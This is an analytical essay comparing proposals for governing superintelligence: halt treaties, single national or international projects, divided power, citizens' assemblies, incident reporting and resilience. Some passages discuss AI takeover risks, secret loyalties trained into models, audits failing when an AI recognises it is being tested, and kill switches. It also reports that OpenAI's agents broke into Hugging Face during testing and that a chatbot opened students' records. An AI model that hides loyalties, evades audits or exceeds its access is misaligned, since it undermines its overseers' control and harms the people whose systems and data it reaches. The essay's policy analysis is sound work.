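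Numerical limits have precedents too. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and START required the two sides to retire more than 4,000 warheads. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Its nuclear arrangements offer a partial solution. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues conclude from this history only that governments can adopt such mechanisms, not that the mechanisms would stop superintelligence.

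There are good reasons for that caution. The computation needed for a capable model keeps falling, unlike the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, which hardly changes. Radiation sensors can detect uranium or plutonium, but a chip gives off no comparable signal when it switches from permitted to forbidden work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived several failures, which a ban on superintelligence might not.

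The political bargain also differs from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while others promised not to acquire any. The MIRI draft would require the two leading AI powers to stop first, and they would give up more than anyone else. START is a closer parallel in this respect, but it took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The IAEA was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, while AI has no equivalent agency.

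The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly start sooner by first covering only data centres of more than 100,000 chips, which are almost impossible to hide, and lowering the limit as inspection improved. Governments could verify compliance from the first day, but a cheating state would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

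### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson and tens of thousands of others. The statement did not say how a ban would work, which made it easy for people with very different politics to sign.

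British legislators took up the idea in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

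In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it official US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere.

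Some employees of AI companies support the American bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-majority Congress, and Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

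*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticizes the bill's definition on the grounds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The wording invites this criticism because it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than Bostrom's. A court could spend years deciding which of today's models meet it. A limit on computation is easier to apply, but it would also ban many models that are probably harmless.

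Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe it would emerge if leaders understood that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state. In the meantime, they suggest smaller steps, such as hotlines, advance notice of large training runs, and declarations of where the big data centres are. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 resembles the proposed hotlines, but neither government has accepted a limit on training.

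### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay whatever good more capable AI might do, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead in AI. They argue that people would keep existing models and could still build narrow systems for medicine or transport. That argument is weaker in late 2026 than when they wrote it, because the best current models can help with AI research. Inspectors might be unable to confirm that these models were doing only permitted work. The treaty would then require their owners to switch the chips off, so people might lose some of the AI they already use.

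Whether a halt is justified depends heavily on how large the danger is. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction can accept a long delay in new medicines, but someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 will see the delay as causing many preventable deaths for little gain in safety.

The treaty would also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Governments would track chip sales, infiltrate smuggling networks, and question researchers about their work. The website version would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. A government could easily turn these powers against its critics. US courts have also not settled whether the government may ban the publication of ideas that private citizens develop on their own. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

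Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also think lawmakers could limit the new powers by defining them narrowly and making their use public. The first point is serious, but it shows only that the present course might be worse. The draft requires inspectors to keep confidential information secure and protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it gives researchers who have followed the rules no way to challenge the monitoring.

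### How a halt would end

The draft has no expiry date and sets no conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions, including a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. All of these are open to dispute, and nobody has said how much agreement among experts would be enough.

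The first two conditions may be impossible to meet while the treaty is in force. Researchers would have to develop alignment methods on models below the treaty's limits, and those methods might not work on far more capable ones. If only tests on stronger systems could provide the missing evidence, the treaty would forbid the experiments needed to end it. Its technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, but each exception would bring someone closer to building the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

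Some people would prefer a short pause, during which AI systems would do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues grant that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But they doubt the plan to rely on AI for the research, because systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the alignment problem, and any that could may already be misaligned.

The United States and China would also have to agree to end the halt, because the council can amend the treaty only by consensus. Either country could keep the treaty in force indefinitely, and might do so if it feared falling behind, whatever the researchers had found. Leaders might instead abandon the treaty early if they believed a secret project was about to succeed. To make an orderly end possible, Scher and colleagues suggest that superintelligence should eventually come from a cautious project under global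 monitoring.

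## A single public project, national or international

Some proposals would stop all developers but one and put that one under public control, whereas a treaty to halt superintelligence would stop them all. A developer without competitors can slow down without falling behind. In Gan's racing condition, setting the number of developers to one gives the same pace as a common rule.

A single public project works only if it has no competitors. If one American and one Chinese project remained, they would still be in a race, although in Gan's main case two racing developers are less dangerous than three.

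### One country's project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, described AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. Reuters reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, 2024).

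In *The Project*, part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily join the government and the big cloud companies in a joint venture, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian applications, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

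Part of the claimed safety gain comes from secrecy. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company can protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and a thief would not be bound by the company's precautions. A merged project with a lead and one chain of command could also delay training by, say, three months if tests of the next model looked ambiguous. Competing companies would each fear being overtaken if they delayed.

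Aschenbrenner is not sure that the government would be competent. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for atomic research funding and at first got only $6,000, and his colleague Leo Szilard thought that official slowness delayed the bomb project by at least a year. Instead of creating a single project, the White House signed an accord in 2026 that left six companies competing.

### An international laboratory

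Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, imagined "The Island", a secure facility with no connection to outside networks, where experts would try to build superintelligence. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave only after proof that it was safe. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, followed the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that governments run together, in removing the profit motive.

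Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution based on this idea. Member states would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations outside the consortium's laboratory, the same limit as in MIRI's later draft treaty. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would withhold AI chips from countries that refused to join. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would build stronger models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop until researchers made a breakthrough.

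In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) adds a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials and halting AI development. Regulators would hold drills to measure how quickly they could stop a training run or withdraw a model.

CERN is a weaker precedent for the proposed laboratory than it seems. Its largest collider is unique because it is expensive, and no law stops anyone else from building one. CERN also publishes its results, while scientists in the proposed laboratory would work in separate compartments and could not do similar work after leaving. Even their safety research might be too dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a method that achieves the same ability with a smaller model, which could also make the largest models much more powerful. They concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories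 as an alternative.

The name "CERN for AI" can also mislead, because CFG's paper of that title proposes that Europeans pool their money to compete in the market for large models, which would add a developer to the race.

The biggest gap in the MAGIC proposal is that it has no voting rule. Miotti would let the laboratory go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had decided it was safe. If American and Chinese leaders disagreed about the evidence, someone would have to decide whose view counted.

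### A venture with shareholders

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a multinational AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring powerful AI sooner, which MacAskill would accept in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

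The United States would own 52% of the venture, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

| | National project (Aschenbrenner) | International laboratory (MAGIC) | Shared venture (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | In the United States, under a joint venture of companies and government | At the laboratory's own secure site or sites | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
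| Model weights | Under government security | Inside the laboratory, cut off from the internet | Owned by the venture, with encrypted parts held by each founder |
| Who decides | A government chain of command, with a role for Congress | No voting rule | Member governments, with votes in proportion to shares |
| Profits | Companies sell civilian uses later, and other countries are offered some benefits | Shared "equitably" among members | Paid in proportion to shares |
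| Outsiders | American companies merge into the project, and other countries face a nonproliferation regime | A ban on runs above 10^24 operations, and chip controls | Members need approval above 10^27 operations, and countries that break the rules lose AI trade |
| Claimed safety gain | Better security and a lead to spend on safety | More capable models only after proof of safety | Time to pause, with no single country in full control |

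Members approved for a run above 10^27 operations would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Models already do a growing share of that research, so a company might struggle to pass such a check today.

Outsiders would receive fairly little money. The venture would divide half of their 10% equally between countries and half by population. If it made $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, a country of 100 million people would receive roughly $0.9 billion, or $9 per person. The American share would be about $1,500 per person. Outsiders would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty. If they believe that promise, it may be worth more to them than the money.

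### Who could block a training run

Suppose the venture has 100 votes. The United States has 52, each of the eight other founders has 2, and the other member governments have 32 in total. Apart from the American share, these numbers are invented. A member proposes training a much more capable model.

| Rule for approving the run | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | The United States |
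| Two-thirds of the votes | The United States, or any other governments with at least 34 votes between them |
| Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | The same governments, or any four founders |

Forethought's proposal applies a simple majority to most decisions, and its list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the United States could start one even if every other member objected. Major decisions do include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals it may have and deciding when to deploy it. The main text requires two-thirds of both votes and founders for these, while the draft treaty attached to it requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the main text's rule also applied to starting a training run, four small founders with 8 votes could stop it.

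The other members could still restrain the United States in advance. The venture's policy on scaling up AI would need two-thirds of the votes, and it could require a pause once AI reached a certain level of capability. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop a training run that it didn't have enough votes to block.

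### Why Intelsat succeeded and the Baruch Plan failed

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the first agreements in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. On some matters, the extra share required dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

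The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The Europeans could not build a competing system, so they settled for access to the technology and a say in running it. They also knew the terms were temporary. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

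The Intelsat agreement took only two years, partly because few countries took part. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would delay them there. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies can share a project, but not that rivals can. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite system in 1971 without doing Intelsat much harm, but a second superintelligence project could endanger everybody.

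The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to include the Soviet Union in international control of nuclear technology. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. The plan would have left the Americans with the bomb, and the knowledge of how to build it, while inspectors entered the Soviet Union. The Soviet government already had its own programme and tested a bomb in 1949.

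China would have similar reasons to distrust the AI venture. Forethought would encourage it to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. China could buy shares in a project it could not block and whose main developer was its rival. The venture's draft treaty would replace its first terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The Americans gave up influence in Intelsat because they expected their lead to shrink. A country whose lead was growing because it controlled AGI would have much less reason to give up influence.

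### How a rival might respond

A national project could speed up the competition it is supposed to win. Rendall and colleagues cite the commission's recommendation that Congress fund "racing to" AGI as an example of American talk of a race. That recommendation would give Chinese officials a strong argument for a larger programme of their own. The Manhattan Project had this effect on the Soviet Union, where Stalin greatly expanded the bomb programme after Hiroshima.

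Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen anyway, and that only a government can keep China from stealing American models. If theft is as easy as he believes, better security would slow China down more than a public announcement would speed it up. But the government can help companies improve their security, and pay for it, without merging them or announcing a race.

Allies might also object. Forethought suggests that countries facing a purely American project might threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, and some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Such threats are hard to imagine today, but they would be more plausible if governments believed that whoever built superintelligent AI first would soon be able to dominate them.

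### Capturing the only project

Ending the race with a single project concentrates enormous power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. Perfect alignment would not prevent a takeover by those people and might make it easier.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project might seize power, even in an established democracy. Senior officials might get exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Someone might also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone while working for one person. If there were several developers, another company's AI might expose the plot or help to resist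 it, but a single project would have no such competitor.

A misaligned AI would benefit from the same arrangement. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who used AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the operation and could not easily use other people to control it.

A coalition offers some protection, because each member fears that the others will dominate it and therefore demands checks. Forethought also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is less likely to support a takeover than a single leader. But half the venture's computers would be in the United States. If the venture's training runs were 3 to 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, the American half could support runs 1.5 to 5 times larger. If the American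 government seized that half, it would have the strongest AI project in the world, unless the kill switches worked.

Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders is meant to prevent this, since two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. MacAskill proposes this only "if technically feasible". The division would protect stored copies better than a model in use, because chips normally need unencrypted weights to run the model.

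### When nobody is left to refuse

Aschenbrenner trusts a government project more than a private one because courts, laws and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained governments for centuries. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power.

Automation removes a check on power even if the law stays the same, because a plot needs fewer people who might refuse. Suppose one needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. All 20 will cooperate only about 1% of the time. If AI takes over the work of 18 of them, the other two will both cooperate 64% of the time. The numbers are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another. Aschenbrenner uses this argument against private companies, noting that once AI had replaced most of the staff, a chief executive could stage a coup without their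 help. The same would be true of a president whose project and army ran on AI.

The AI itself could be trained to refuse. Forethought wants the venture's rules to prevent its AI from being loyal to any one country or person, and would require a two-thirds vote to set these limits. This might work better than relying on officials to refuse, because every copy of the AI would do so. But someone with the weights and enough computers could retrain the model without asking the other members, and then every copy would obey.

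Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the best systems. Like other tests, audits can fail if the AI recognises that it is being tested, and a secret loyalty might not be visible until the day of the coup. Shared access is more robust, since a parliament or a court with an equally capable AI could at least look for signs of a plot. This would help only if they could act before the plotters cut off their access.

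Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not control the army, the police and the tax office at once. A single project conflicts with that advice. The venture could hire two companies to build separate models and check each other's work, but it would then have to stop them from racing each other.

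## Divided power, public participation and resilience

A single AI project gives enormous power to whoever runs it, and a market of competing companies leaves that power with a few executives. Some critics trust neither arrangement. They propose dividing control among institutions that can block one another, giving the public a direct say, or strengthening society's defences so that less depends on who controls the AI.

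### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic trains Claude on a long statement of principles that it calls a constitution. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, published in January 2026, the political economist Andy Hall finds the latest version thoughtful but says it is not a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow", and nobody outside the company could hold it to its principles if it abandoned them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, extends the complaint to the whole industry. Stanger argues that people increasingly read, deliberate and decide through AI, but a few private firms write its rules, and the people who depend on it have no say in those rules and cannot opt out.

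Political constitutions deal with this problem by dividing authority. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, wanted each branch of government to have both the means and a motive to resist the others. Divided authority can survive some bad rulers, which is useful when nobody knows who will control the most capable AI. It also limits the people who train, connect and redirect a superintelligent AI, so it works even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, as long as those people still control the AI. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) proposes dividing powers over algorithms inside ordinary organisations too.

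### Who would have to consent

The table shows one way a democracy might divide the main decisions about superintelligence. It is only an illustration.

| Decision | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Set the limits on capability and risk | The legislature, after public consultation |
| Train a model above those limits | The developer's board, a licensing agency, and a scientific panel that the legislature appoints |
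| Connect the model to weapons, power grids or the tax system | The department that would use it, the licensing agency and the legislature |
| Change the model's goals | The developer, the licensing agency, and a court that checks for loyalty to any person or party |
| Halt a training run in an emergency | Any one of the bodies that approved it |
| Resume after a halt | All the bodies that approved it |

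Suppose three bodies must all approve a training run, and each has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous one by mistake. If their errors are independent, all three will approve a dangerous run only 0.8% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe run, at least one will refuse it 27% of the time. Requiring only two approvals would cut wrongful refusals to about 3%, but would let through about 10% of dangerous runs. Unanimity therefore makes more sense for decisions that nobody can reverse.

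If all three bodies relied on the developer's test results, their errors would not be independent. Rost expects separate checks on a superintelligence to fail together for a similar reason, so each body would need its own experts and its own access to the model.

Dividing power mainly improves two of the five tasks, by making reckless decisions less likely and letting one institution correct another's mistakes. It does less for observing the system or judging its risk. Enforcement still falls to the executive branch, which may be getting harder to restrain. Two Yale legal scholars warn that replacing human officials with AI agents could displace the mechanisms that keep the executive within the law (*Ramakrishnan & West on the Constitution of Artificial Intelligence*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

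Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI removes the human limitations that constrained even the most powerful American presidents. The version published by the Institute for Law & AI describes five mechanisms. Four expand what a president can do in emergencies, law enforcement, national security and the control of information. The fifth tightens the president's control over how the government uses these powers. None requires superintelligence, or even AI as generally capable as a person. If the executive automates its work before the courts and the legislature do, a formally equal division of powers will favour the president.

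### Citizens' assemblies

Elected politicians and officials would still make most decisions in such a scheme. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, wants ordinary people to make some of them, for instance through citizens' assemblies. These are groups of citizens, usually chosen at random, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a recommendation. O'Sullivan would give them real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or predictive policing. He thinks citizens can decide what AI should be for without knowing how to train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

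Ireland has used a citizens' assembly to consider a question at least as divisive as AI governance. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen members spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and recommended liberalising it. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's role was advisory, but its recommendation was close to what the wider public wanted.

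In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's own rules, and it showed less bias on a standard test. However, Anthropic ran the exercise and could have ignored the outcome.

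Neither trial asked people to estimate a technical risk, and an assembly would probably be poor at judging whether a particular model could escape its sandbox. It would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, or how to weigh delayed medicines against a chance of catastrophe, because experts have no special authority on those questions. Under a licensing system, an assembly could recommend the risk limit and outside assessors could judge whether a company exceeded it.

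Public bodies also need the power to act on what they decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed federal framework does not provide it. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time.

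### Oversight without the industry's permission

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) wants the law to guarantee that outsiders learn about failures. A university hired Anna August, a professional AI auditor, to examine a chatbot that answered general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. She found that it had started opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it because no rule required one.

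August calls this a near miss, and most of the organisations she audits keep no record of such events. The EU's AI Act would not have required a report. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027. A near miss that harms nobody does not count as a serious incident.

She proposes that the law require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and admit independent auditors to their testing environments as well as their products. The audit requirement fits the events of 2026 well, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. According to August, OpenAI's own staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before outsiders learned of it. A legal deadline might have brought those signs to a regulator in time, if the law counted them as an incident.

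Defining an incident is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. A narrow definition would miss cases like the university's chatbot, while a broad one might overwhelm the regulator with reports. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them by late September.

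Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares those run by regulators with those run by agencies that do not regulate. American pilots, for example, report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Staff at AI companies might likewise be more candid with an agency that could not fine their employer, but a regulator would still need prompt reports of actual break-ins.

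These rules would greatly improve observation and help regulators learn, but they include no power to stop a model. August presents this as an advantage because the rules don't require anyone to slow down, and she expects no pause since no company or country can risk stopping first. That makes her plan easier to pass than a treaty or a risk cap. It also leaves companies with as much reason to race as before, so governments would see the danger more clearly without necessarily reducing it.

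### Keeping power away from capable systems

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put it at the centre of their approach to AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

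People who fear superintelligence worry that as AI systems become more capable, they will gain enough power to escape human control. Many of them focus on making a system's goals safe because they doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on denying AI systems power, using methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering such as giving each system only the access it needs, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible.

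They would also place most defences at the points attackers target. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people better than training the model to refuse. These defences would also work against a misaligned AI that sent phishing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor group the measures they favour by how well each would work if their view of AI were wrong.

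| Purpose | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, expertise in government, transparency | Still helpful |
| Prepare for harm | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still helpful |
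| Spread AI and its regulation more widely | Openly released models, more competition, several regulators | May make it harder to control |

They advise governments to pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course. The first three groups should be acceptable to nearly everyone, including supporters of a treaty.

The main dispute is over whether to restrict who may have powerful AI, a policy Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. It includes licences and export controls, which they oppose with limited exceptions. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. If everyone relied on a few permitted models, a single flaw could also cause harm everywhere, as when worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. And a society that had counted on restriction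 would be unprepared when a model leaked.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in light of a year of rapid AI progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor et al. argue that AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to check, and that most measures of self-improvement use such tasks.

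### Whether adoption really sets the pace

The case for resilience is strongest if institutions have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that they would, because organisations take much longer to use a technology well than engineers take to improve it. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

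*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This counts against the prediction that adoption would stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences, though it also makes resilience more urgent.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. A tie does not refute the prediction, and would be expected if both teams were close to the limit of what anyone can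 foresee. A year before the spring, however, the professionals had led by about 20 points, so the bots caught up quickly.

The break-in at Hugging Face poses a more basic problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected the risks to come mainly from deployment. These agents did their damage before any customer had adopted them. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research, however slowly hospitals, courts or regulators adapt. The break-in still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about defences, since better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents whatever OpenAI had done.

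### The case against the superintelligence story

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence shifts power to AI companies. An executive who warns that AI could destroy humanity while racing to build it appears to be one of the few people responsible enough to handle it. The warning then justifies enormous investment, light regulation and decisions made by a handful of experts. Public debate seems dispensable when extinction is at stake, and people who think superintelligence is inevitable don't ask whether to build it.

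O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. The board had the legal power to fire him, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with the interests of investors.

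He writes that harms that don't depend on superintelligence get too little attention. Software times warehouse workers' movements, content moderators suffer trauma for low pay, and governments use facial recognition against protesters. He points to groups that already govern technology differently, such as unions that negotiate over workplace algorithms and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a collective resource. Strauss and O'Reilly are also suspicious of the superintelligence story, but they would rely on disclosure to investors, while he would rely on democratic control.

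An executive can profit from a warning that is also true, so O'Sullivan's account of motives does not show how large the danger is. He notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record was a stronger reason for doubt in 2025 than it is now, after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems and took over much of the work of AI research. Warnings about AI also don't always help the companies, since MIRI and the sponsors of the American and British bills use them to argue for a ban.

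His argument about who gains authority is stronger. The White House Accord leaves six companies to write their own standards. A president can also use the story to gain authority. *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) objects that Donald Trump calls AI "superior intelligence" and claims to be its indispensable guardian. Companies can also adopt their critics' vocabulary. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The money may do a great deal of good, but emphasizing resilience can also shift responsibility for safety from the developer to everyone else.

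### Slow decisions and fast AI

Ireland took about a year and a half to go from its citizens' assembly's first meeting to the referendum. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes the same time to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts. An assembly that began work only when the danger became obvious could report too late to be useful.

Supporters of divided power can answer that slow institutions are a problem only if developers may continue while the institutions deliberate. A training run that needs three consents would have to wait for all of them, although a single official could order an emergency halt. The legislature or an assembly would have to settle the limits and the grounds for a halt in advance. This answer does not cover foreign developers, who need nobody's consent, or a model that improves so much during an approved run that the halt comes too late.

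AI could also make the institutions themselves faster. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes using AI to reinvent how people govern themselves. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson says AI could make democracies more responsive and help societies coordinate during rapid change. A legislature might use it to read thousands of incident reports or compare public submissions. But legislators who could not keep up without AI would depend on the companies they were supposed to oversee, unless they had independent systems and staff who could check the results.

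### Harms that cannot be undone

Resilience normally improves through experience, because people repair the damage and prepare better for the next shock. They cannot do that after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience also includes making shocks less likely to cause any harm. A hardened power grid might prevent a disaster as well as speed up recovery from one.

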